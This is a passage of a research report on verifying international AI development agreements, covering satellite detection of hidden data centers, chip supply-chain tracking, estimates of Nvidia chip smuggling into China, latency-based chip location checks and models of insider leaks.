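Heim and Pilz still seem to be right about chips. When Epoch AI has no direct information, it infers the type of chip from what the site's owner was acquiring about three months before the site opened, which only works if the owner is known. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia has 221 MW of IT power, but describes its chips only as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. At a secret site, an analyst might not know whether the chips were new or four years old, which would leave the same threefold uncertainty about computing capacity as an estimate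 from power records.

### Heat seen from orbit

Thermal infrared cameras record the radiation that warm objects emit, so they can work at night. USGS's *Thermal Infrared Remote Sensing at Yellowstone 201* explains how scientists calculate temperatures from these images. They first convert each pixel's stored number into radiance, a measure of the radiation reaching the sensor at a given wavelength. They then assume an emissivity, or how strongly a surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, and calculate the temperature from Planck's law. If the assumed emissivity is wrong, the temperature will be too. Bare metal radiates weakly, for example, so a hot metal roof may look cool.

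Thermal images are also much coarser than optical ones. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026. Its 3.5-meter pixels are unusually fine for a thermal satellite, but each covers about as much ground as 136 pixels in a 30-centimeter optical image. An analyst might be able to tell a warm row of chillers from a cooler roof, but could not count their fans.

A single warm roof is weak evidence, because the sun heats every roof and many factories give off heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a steady temperature would be more informative. An office building cools at night, while a data center's cooling equipment should stay warm overnight and on weekends. An analyst would need several images taken at different hours, preferably including some at night, to see the difference. Smelters and chemical plants also run through the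 night, so this method would produce many of the same false alarms as a search for flat electricity demand.

A facility can release a large amount of heat without getting very hot. If a 750 MW facility spread its heat evenly over a square kilometer, it would release 750 watts per square meter, which is comparable to strong sunlight. But much of that heat leaves in moving air, and evaporative towers carry a large part away as water vapor, so the surfaces a thermal camera measures may be only moderately warm.

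Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, but the published evidence is thin. In December 2025 SatVu released a thermal image of a Bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, and said that heat from the chillers and transformers showed which parts were active. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that SatVu didn't name the facility, but that Rockdale has a 700 MW mine run by Riot Platforms. SatVu's first satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, so the image was probably about two years old when the company released it. SatVu also sells such images, and if this one does show the Riot mine, the target was much easier to find than a 20 MW cluster in an industrial district would be.

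The independent research examines the effects of known data centers rather than ways to find hidden ones. *Towards A Comprehensive Assessment of AI's Environmental Impact* (2024) used satellite measurements to study Northern Virginia, which has a large and growing concentration of data centers, and found changes in several environmental measures. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often thermal images can pick out a data center among ordinary buildings, or how often they produce false positives. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging to future research.

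### Small, shared and underground sites

At least one published test has used optical images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program by Joshua Clymer, which classifies buildings from satellite images, recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to locate the detection limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure for the smallest detectable site rests on this one analysis.

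Cooling equipment plausibly explains a detection limit near 10 MW. By one estimate, 10,000 H100e would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but would need cooling towers or a large chiller plant. A row of towers beside such a small building would be unusual. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning and has no distinctive appearance.

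Given the power needs estimated earlier, optical satellites could plausibly find facilities built for runs of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, but they are a poor way to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but that nobody could rule out an actively concealed facility of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e. A cluster inside an existing industrial complex would be hard to detect, for example, because the complex may already have substations, cooling towers and a lot of waste heat, and an optical image might show nothing new.

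A facility could also be underground, which Wasil and colleagues list as a limit on remote sensing. Satellite images would not show the hall itself, but they might show its excavation, which needs roads and machinery and produces a lot of earth and rock. The Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial satellite images to identify new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Analysts already had good reason to watch Lop Nur, so the example is stronger evidence that satellites can monitor a suspected site than that they can find an unknown one.

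*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes geophysical detection of underground construction. Geophysical instruments pick up vibrations, sound or magnetic disturbances, which digging and heavy machinery can produce. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how large a facility would have to be for this to work, and they warn that concealment can suppress the signals. Some instruments would have to be fairly close to the site, which may require the host government's permission. An analyst who found a tunnel would still have to work out whether it was for a cluster, a mine or a military bunker.

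### Searching a whole country

Epoch AI usually learns about a data center from company announcements, news reports, social media or existing databases before it examines any images. For example, when it read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Because of what they had read, the analysts had to search only one county instead of the whole country, and they knew which company's buildings to look for. Occasionally they find a site by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites, but those were in the same business park.

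An academic paper, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), used a similar method. It matched a list of addresses to a map of more than 64 million American buildings, then used high-resolution images to check that each address fell within a building that could reasonably be a data center. A search for clandestine facilities would have to begin with the 64 million buildings. Most are far too small, but many thousands would remain.

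As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest includes sites that opened before 2024 and smaller ones that Epoch AI has not tried to add. Presumably few of their owners are hiding them, so the 46 percent figure is not the chance that a hidden site would be detected. But with so much capacity missing from the database, a hidden cluster would not stand out as the only large site not listed.

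The Federation of American Scientists doubts that optical images are well suited to finding data centers from scratch, partly because the buildings can look too generic. False alarms also increase with the number of buildings searched. Suppose a country has 100,000 industrial buildings, one of which conceals a cluster. An image classifier that has a 90 percent chance of detecting the cluster and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings would flag about 1,000 harmless ones, and any given flagged building would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being the right one. Reducing the false alarms to 10 would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, and a classifier that strict would probably miss more hidden sites.

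A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, a government could examine 1,000 candidate sites more closely for about $1 million. Inspecting 1,000 factories in person would be far more expensive, and few governments would allow it. Baker and colleagues therefore expect satellite images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses images this way, to check what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to decide where to send inspectors.

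Searchers could also compare images from different dates and look only at places that have changed. A large new campus usually begins with cleared land, which free Sentinel-2 images can show. This would shorten the list considerably, but it would miss any cluster installed in an existing building.

A search that finds nothing can provide some reassurance, but how much depends on the chance that it would have found a hidden site if there were one (the detection probability). For example, analysts might initially think there is a 50 percent chance that a country has one hidden site. They run the classifier, reliably check every flagged building, and find no cluster. With a detection probability of 90 percent, the chance that a hidden site exists falls to about 9 percent. If concealment has reduced the detection probability to 50 percent, the chance of a hidden site falls only to 33 percent.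 No published test has measured the detection probability for sites that someone was trying to hide.

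## Can the chips and equipment be counted and tracked?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends putting more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for data centers, because only a handful of companies can make the chips a cluster needs, while a country may have thousands of buildings that could hold one.

### Why follow the chips?

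Scher and Thiergart worry that a hostile government could replace one cluster of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000 each and train a single model on all of them. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a government that already had the chips could probably hide a site that size. Even if such distributed training worked only modestly well, searching for large buildings would become less useful.

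They also point out that an AI agreement would concern AI chips, which most data centers don't have. According to a 2024 estimate they cite, more than 80 percent of the electricity used by data centers went to other kinds of computing. To inspect every data center above 5 MW, inspectors would have to visit hundreds or thousands of buildings, including some that run classified government networks. Most visits would only confirm that there were no AI chips.

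Fewer than 20 fabrication plants make the chips. A verifier could record each chip as it left the plant and track it afterward.

This only works if the verifier records each chip at the start. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and fits on a pallet, so 5,000 chips would fill 625 pallets. Pallets that drop out of the records are much easier to move than a data center and no easier to see from orbit. Scher and Thiergart want governments to monitor data center construction too, and they think that may be enough when a government is only regulating its own companies.

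### Who keeps the records?

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone can train a model on it. The designer draws the circuits. A factory called a foundry prints them onto silicon wafers, and another company makes high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory, and a server maker installs the finished chips in machines. The table lists the main companies at each step and what their records could show.

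| Step | Main companies | What their records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei in China | Quantities ordered, customers, each chip's identity |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan; SMIC in China | Wafers processed, share of usable processors |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks shipped, and to whom |
| Packaging | TSMC and a few specialist firms | Finished chips, units that failed testing |
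| Servers | Foxconn, Dell, Super Micro and others | Serial numbers in each server, delivery address |
| Distribution | Many resellers and freight companies | Invoices, customs declarations, stated end user |
| Operation | Cloud companies, AI developers, governments | Equipment lists, repairs, software logs |

These companies count different things, so an investigator can check one set of records against another. For example, an H100 has five working stacks of memory, and a wafer has room for about 60 processors of that size. Making 100,000 H100s therefore takes 500,000 memory stacks and at least 1,700 wafers, and more wafers in practice because some processors are defective. If a foundry processed far more wafers than the designer's sales would require, someone would have to explain the difference.

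A high defect rate could be the explanation, but a dishonest company could exaggerate that rate. The memory records would help check the reported rate, because a manufacturer has little reason to attach expensive memory to a processor that has already failed its tests.

The records become harder to use further down the table because there are many more companies to ask and some of them may be lying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the U.S. Commerce Department's export-control agency that took effect on November 19, tries to improve matters by requiring data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency thinks diversion is more likely than usual. Companies headquartered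 in the United States are exempt if exporters report the shipments.

Foundries and packaging plants must presume that an advanced processor belongs to a restricted category. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the US government has not approved the chip's designer. This makes it harder for a customer to order AI chips by claiming they are something else.

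The rule also covers chips that stay in a foreign data center while Chinese companies use them remotely. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US government measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is only about 760 H100s. Exporters are expected to keep records of the data center's customer checks. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, they must resolve the matter before shipping. The rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, but these records could also help someone trying to account for the world's chips.

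None of this gives foreign investigators access to the records of Huawei or SMIC. If the Chinese government wanted to hide a cluster, it could use chips made at home and classify the factory's output, just as it could classify the power company's records. Foreign analysts might still use a factory's imported machinery to estimate how many chips it could make. Sales and service records from ASML, a Dutch company that makes scanners for printing circuits onto wafers, would help. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress is considering a bill, the Match Act, that would make ASML seek American permission before servicing restricted tools. The bill might slow Chinese chip production, but with fewer service visits, foreigners could also learn less about that production.

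### Transformers, chillers and switches

A cluster also needs other equipment whose purchase leaves records. The transformers that connect a large site to the grid are usually built to order and can take years to arrive. If each handled 100 MW, a 750 MW facility would need at least eight. The manufacturer would know the buyer and the delivery address long before anyone installed a chip, so transformer orders are a good early sign of a large site. They are only weak evidence of AI, because smelters, wind farms and utilities buy these transformers too.

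Chillers have serial numbers and need regular maintenance, so the manufacturer or a local contractor may know where each one is. Hospitals and factories also buy chillers, but an order large enough to remove hundreds of megawatts of heat would be unusual for either.

Networking equipment is more specific to large clusters. In a common design called a fat tree, three layers of switches allow any chip to send data to any other at full speed. Such a network can connect 65,536 chips using 5,120 switches with 64 ports each. A builder might use fewer, larger switches, but would still need many fast ports and optical cables. Few customers other than cloud companies and large laboratories place orders that size. These orders would probably come at about the same time as the chips, so they give less warning than transformers.

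Any one of these purchases could have an ordinary explanation. It would be much harder to explain why a supposed warehouse needed large electrical transformers, industrial chillers and thousands of fast network switches, but an investigator would need records from several industries to notice the combination.

### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors use a material balance to check whether uranium or plutonium is missing. The equivalent for chips is:

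chips made − chips located − chips scrapped = chips unaccounted for

The result is an estimate of how much computing capacity someone could be hiding. It can be useful even if nobody knows where to look, since a country with very few missing chips can't have a large hidden cluster. A large number of missing chips doesn't prove that a cluster exists, because the chips might be in storage, scattered among small companies or wrongly recorded.

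The main weakness is that a small percentage error can amount to a lot of chips. If the world held 200 million H100e, an error of 1 percent would be 2 million H100e, enough to fill four of the 500,000 H100e facilities considered earlier. If those chips worked together at 40 percent of their maximum speed, they could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about two weeks.

Errors in the other terms make the problem worse. Suppose that manufacturers have made 200 million H100e, inspectors have located 190 million and operators have scrapped 9 million, leaving a gap of 1 million. If the first two figures could each be wrong by 1 percent and the third by 10 percent, the errors are 2 million, 1.9 million and 0.9 million. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 2.9 million. Because this is larger than the gap, an investigator could not say whether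 anything was missing.

The world's stock is much smaller now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats 660,000 H100e as about 3 percent of the total at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of around 22 million. One percent of that is 220,000 H100e, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. As the stock grows, the same percentage error will conceal more computing capacity.

Chips have one advantage over nuclear material because they are separate objects that can each carry a serial number, whereas plutonium is often a powder or a liquid that inspectors have to weigh and sample. If inspectors can match every number in the factory's records to a chip they have located or confirmed as scrap, they don't need to estimate the totals. The remaining errors would come mainly from false records, chips that a factory never declared and chips sold before the counting began. The older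 chips would matter for a long time. If the total stock grew to 200 million H100e, the 22 million from the end of 2025 would still be 11 percent of it, and 11 times the combined capacity of the four hidden facilities in the earlier example.

A material balance can also work for a single company. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. At Megaspeed's sites, Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The remaining 50,000, mostly Nvidia B200s, would amount to about 111,000 H100e.

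This doesn't establish that the chips went to China. Some could have been in storage or on their way to another site, and Epoch AI's calculations allow that none may have been diverted. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe as allegations the claims that Megaspeed helped supply restricted chips to China. Still, the comparison raised a specific question for one company to answer, which a worldwide balance would not do.

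### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China is the best available test of how well governments can track AI chips. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also required licenses to export the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia developed to comply with the earlier rules. Epoch AI estimated how many chips smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025, using evidence from the Chinese market and from outside the country.

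For the evidence outside China, Epoch AI collected indictments and investigative reports about "diversion", in which chips leave legitimate sales channels. It left out attempts known to have failed. The 12 cases it found cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. They range from a college student who handled six chips to a case involving servers from the American company Super Micro, with about 141,000 H100e. Super Micro and Megaspeed together make up almost 90 percent of the total, so the total depends heavily on whether the allegations involving those two are right.

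Epoch AI then estimated how much diversion had gone undetected. It ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible values for each unknown. The unknowns included how accurate the allegations were, with a median of 80 percent, and how many of the chips in each case actually reached China. The most important was the share of all diversion that had come to light, for which Epoch AI used a median of 25 percent and a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent. (A note in the same report gives the upper end as 60 percent.) The true number of diverted chips is four times what journalists and prosecutors have found if they have found a quarter of them, and ten times if they have found a tenth.

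No one has directly measured that share. Epoch AI based its figure partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It considers these closer comparisons than drug smuggling because chip diversion also involves financial fraud. It also assumed a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals.

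The evidence inside China concerns resale. Selling restricted chips is not illegal there, so sellers advertise and journalists can contact them. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time. Epoch AI estimated total sales by multiplying the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each. It assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year for most of the period, and allowed for larger sellers while the H20 restriction was in force in mid-2025. It then added chips that buyers obtained without these middlemen, which it thought were probably about a fifth of the total.

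| Estimate of chips smuggled to China through 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion evidence | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale evidence | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. Most of the smuggling happened in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e were smuggled, compared with 159,000 in 2024. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries, a practice that was generally legal at the time.

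The combined interval is probably somewhat too narrow. Epoch AI averaged the two simulations' results, giving more weight to diversion, and it acknowledges that averaging narrows the interval and raises the median. This is why the combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either simulation's lower bound. If both methods are wrong in the same direction, averaging them won't correct the error. Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the true figure is above 300,000, but its interval implies a slightly more than 5 percent chance that the figure is lower.

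Other researchers have reached broadly similar numbers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, with an interval of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100e, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Their agreement is less reassuring because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI's resale calculation follows the same method.

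Even the low end of these estimates is a lot of leakage for a system meant to stop the trade. The median estimate would be more than enough for the 500,000 H100e facility if one buyer had all the chips, but the reporting describes many sellers and many orders of a few hundred chips.

If the median estimate is right, public allegations already cover up to about two fifths of the smuggled chips. A government trying to keep its cluster secret for years would have to worry about every supplier and broker it had used, since any of them might be caught over another deal.

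### How the cases came to light

The Super Micro case is the largest prosecution so far. According to the indictment described in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, three men associated with the company began conspiring around October 2023 to send about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China without licenses. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The other two, a Super Micro co-founder and a sales manager, have not been convicted, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

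The servers went first to a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, this company could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. Checking its electricity supply might have shown the same thing. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 80,000 chips, which would need 120 MW at 1.5 kW per chip. A buyer without a data center of about that size would be worth inspecting.

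The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before prosecutors announced the charges, but it is unclear what first made officials suspicious. An officer later went to inspect the servers. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker had filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, and that the real ones were already in China. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, according to the Justice Department's account in The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. The case shows the risk of relying on counting boxes and reading labels. An inspector who had turned on a sample of the servers and read the chips' IDs electronically would have been harder to deceive.

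On October 1, 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company in California, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. He allegedly shipped them through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about who would use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Three federal agencies are investigating, but the article doesn't report how they learned of the scheme. In September, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

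Journalists have exposed other cases by starting with hardware found in China. Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, at a data center in Shanghai. Their manufacturer, Gigabyte, then confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte's records could link the servers to their first buyer only after someone had found the servers.

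Nvidia's own visits have not always stopped a sale. A broker who called himself William told reporters he had arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to visit the site, but Epoch AI notes that they were there to check that the equipment was installed properly.

These schemes are usually exposed late. About 29 months passed between the start of the alleged Super Micro scheme and the charges in March 2026, and Lui was arrested almost two years or more after the shipments. Investigators may have known about either scheme earlier than the public. By the time charges are filed, a training run could be long finished, whereas tracking might reveal missing chips while the buyer is still assembling the cluster.

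### Registries and location checks

A chip registry lists each chip with its owner and location. Every sale, move, repair or disposal would change an entry, and an inspector could choose entries at random and ask to see the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple version that could start immediately, in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure no one removes any.

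A registry that checks locations remotely would require fewer visits. Each chip would contain a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. The registry would hold a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one. To check a chip, a trusted server at a known location sends it a new random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server confirms the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

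The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the exchange takes *t* seconds, the distance can't be greater than:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × *t* ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways. Each millisecond of delay therefore allows at most 100 kilometers.

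Suppose a company has registered a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from a trusted server in Singapore. A round trip by cable would take at least 3 milliseconds. Cables don't run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign, so the reply might arrive after 10 milliseconds. That would put the chip within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore. Even China's Hainan island is about 2,000 kilometers away, so the chip can't be in mainland China. If part of the signal traveled by radio at the full speed of light, the limit would still be only 1,500 kilometers.

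A slow reply is much less informative. A 40-millisecond reply would show only that the chip was within 4,000 kilometers, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai. The chip might have moved, or the network might be busy. The server would have to try again, and other trusted servers nearby would help. Chips may also fail to reply because they are broken, in storage or disconnected for security reasons. If 2 percent of the chips in a registry of 100,000 were offline, 2,000 would need follow-up.

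The method depends on the private key staying inside the chip. If someone extracted it, another computer near the declared location could answer for a chip that was elsewhere, and the signature and the delay would both look right. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem and think that chips would probably need better protection against tampering. Chips would also need to have the right hardware built in at the factory, although a second processor could be added to existing ones. A government that made its own chips for a secret cluster would presumably leave this hardware out. A location check also would not show what the chip is computing, so inspectors would have to establish that in other ways.

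People also disagree about whether location checks would make chips less secure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for them, thinks the checks can protect customers' privacy without enabling government surveillance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that the added features would give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. The severity of this risk would depend on the design, since a chip that can only sign a number gives an attacker less to exploit than one that accepts commands from a distant server.

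### American law and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced American chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. The Senate has separately approved a bill to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

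A July 2025 draft of the act, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic audits at the customer's site, certification by American companies that control the chips, and signals exchanged with a trusted server. The act would therefore not necessarily require remote location checks, and the methods would provide quite different levels of confidence. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator might have time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training and presents the post as a quick reading of the bill, but the dummy servers in the Super Micro case are a good reason to take the objection seriously.

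The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

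Nvidia already has software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that does some of this counting and tracking. It announced the software as an optional service in December 2025. Operators install a small program on their servers that reports the chips' condition to a central portal. The May 2026 release also keeps an inventory across sites and cryptographically checks the hardware's integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be.

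On November 30, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a server company executive who would gladly adopt it if that helped his customers in Malaysia get approval for their chips. But Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

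The software covered a little over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. Even if each were equal to two or three H100s, that would be only about 1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The software runs on machines the operator controls, so it is better suited to helping honest customers prove where their chips are than to catching a government that has obtained chips secretly. If every legitimate neocloud used it, though, a customer whose chips stopped reporting would be easier to notice.

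Legislation won't close this gap quickly. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose its requirement. The requirement would then apply to chips exported, re-exported, or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already installed abroad would apparently not be covered unless they changed hands or moved.

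## How do the people who build and run a project give it away?

A registry can't track chips that a government made itself or bought before tracking began. But people still have to install those chips, cool them and write the code that runs on them, and any of them might reveal the project.

### Who has to know?

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about an undeclared cluster. Construction crews, maintenance staff and guards work at the site. Suppliers sell it chips, energy and equipment, and finance, procurement and legal staff handle the contracts. Researchers and engineers run the training, and officials order and coordinate the project. If the operator has to get around monitoring devices or locks on the chips, it also needs specialists to do that. Employees' families may have information too, since they may notice a new job, a move or long absences.

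Most of these people know only part of what the project is doing. The table is a rough guide, and the details would depend on how managers organized the work.

| Group | Would probably know | Might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and electricians | Location, size, power supply | What the computers are for |
| Cooling technicians | How much heat the site removes | Who uses the chips |
| Chip and equipment suppliers | Quantities, delivery address | The real buyer, if a broker placed the order |
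| Guards | Who comes and goes | What they do inside |
| AI researchers | Size and aim of the training run | Where the chips are, if they work remotely |
| Officials in charge | Location, cost and purpose | Technical details |
| Families | A new job, a move, absences | Nearly everything else |

The papers that describe well-known models suggest how many people do the AI work. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most builders and suppliers' staff, and the GPT-4 list also leaves out Microsoft, whose cloud division supported the training. But none of these companies was trying to keep its team small, so a secret project might manage with fewer researchers.

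Managers can also let only a small group know that the project breaks an agreement. They might tell the electricians that the building is an ordinary commercial data center, and the researchers that the government has properly declared their project.

A cover story hides a site's purpose better than its existence. An electrician who believes it may freely mention a 100 MW connection to a friend, and an investigator with a satellite image of the same area might see why it matters. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that employees who are unaware of a violation may still know facts that contradict their employer's declarations.

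### A simple model of leaks

Suppose that *N* people could expose a project, and that each has the same small chance, *r*, of doing so in any year. The group will then produce an average of *N* × *r* exposures a year. If people act independently and one exposure is enough to end the secret, the chance that the project is still secret after *t* years is:

chance of secrecy = exp(−*N* × *r* × *t*)

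Here exp(−*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*. Suppose *r* is 1 in 10,000. With 2,000 insiders over three years, *N* × *r* × *t* is 0.6, and the chance of secrecy is 55 percent. With 4,000 insiders, it is 30 percent. If 2,000 insiders know that the site exists but only 500 of them know its purpose, the purpose has an 86 percent chance of staying secret for three years.

The number of insiders will change as the project moves from construction to operation. We can allow for this by replacing *N* × *t* with the total number of person-years during which someone could talk. For example, 3,000 people might build a site over 18 months and 500 others might then run it for another 18. That makes 5,250 person-years and a 59 percent chance that the project stays secret. But if the builders are as likely to talk after they leave as before, the total rises to 9,750 person-years and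 the chance falls to 38 percent.

The assumption that people leak independently is doubtful. A wage dispute, for instance, might lead several people to talk at once. When leaks cluster like this, the chance of no leak is higher than the formula gives for the same average number of leaks. The larger problem is that *r* is unknown.

### Can past leaks tell us the rate?

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016, PLOS ONE) is the best-known attempt to estimate the leak rate. Grimes wanted to show that conspiracies as large as a faked moon landing would quickly be exposed, and he based his estimate on three real American scandals. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the National Security Agency (NSA), in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, the Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis and withheld penicillin after doctors knew it worked, until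 Peter Buxtun alerted the press in 1972. In the 1990s, Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the FBI's laboratory was using unsound forensic methods.

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the rate from that. The last column below shows the results of using his rates in the formula above.

| Case | People (maximum) | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year | Chance that 2,000 people keep a secret for three years |
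|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 98% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 98% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 | 23% |

His own formula caps the whole group's average at one leak a year, which would raise the last figure to 31 percent and barely change the others. Either way, the rates differ by a factor of 60, enough to make the difference between a secret that is almost safe and one that will probably come out.

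He used the lowest rate, to be generous to the conspirators, and still concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more soon become untenable. That conclusion depends on keeping the chance of exposure below 5 percent, which would limit a conspiracy to about 2,500 people for five years or 1,257 for ten. A government in a hurry might accept far more risk. If it needed only three years and accepted a one-in-three chance of exposure, the same rate would allow more than 30,000 insiders. The study is therefore weaker evidence that a secret training project would be exposed than its conclusion suggests.

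The philosopher Kurtis Hagen has published the most detailed criticism, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He objects that all three cases are conspiracies that were exposed. Nobody can count the ones that stayed secret, and leaving them out makes leaks look more common than they are. Grimes admits this possible bias but thinks his cautious choices elsewhere outweigh it.

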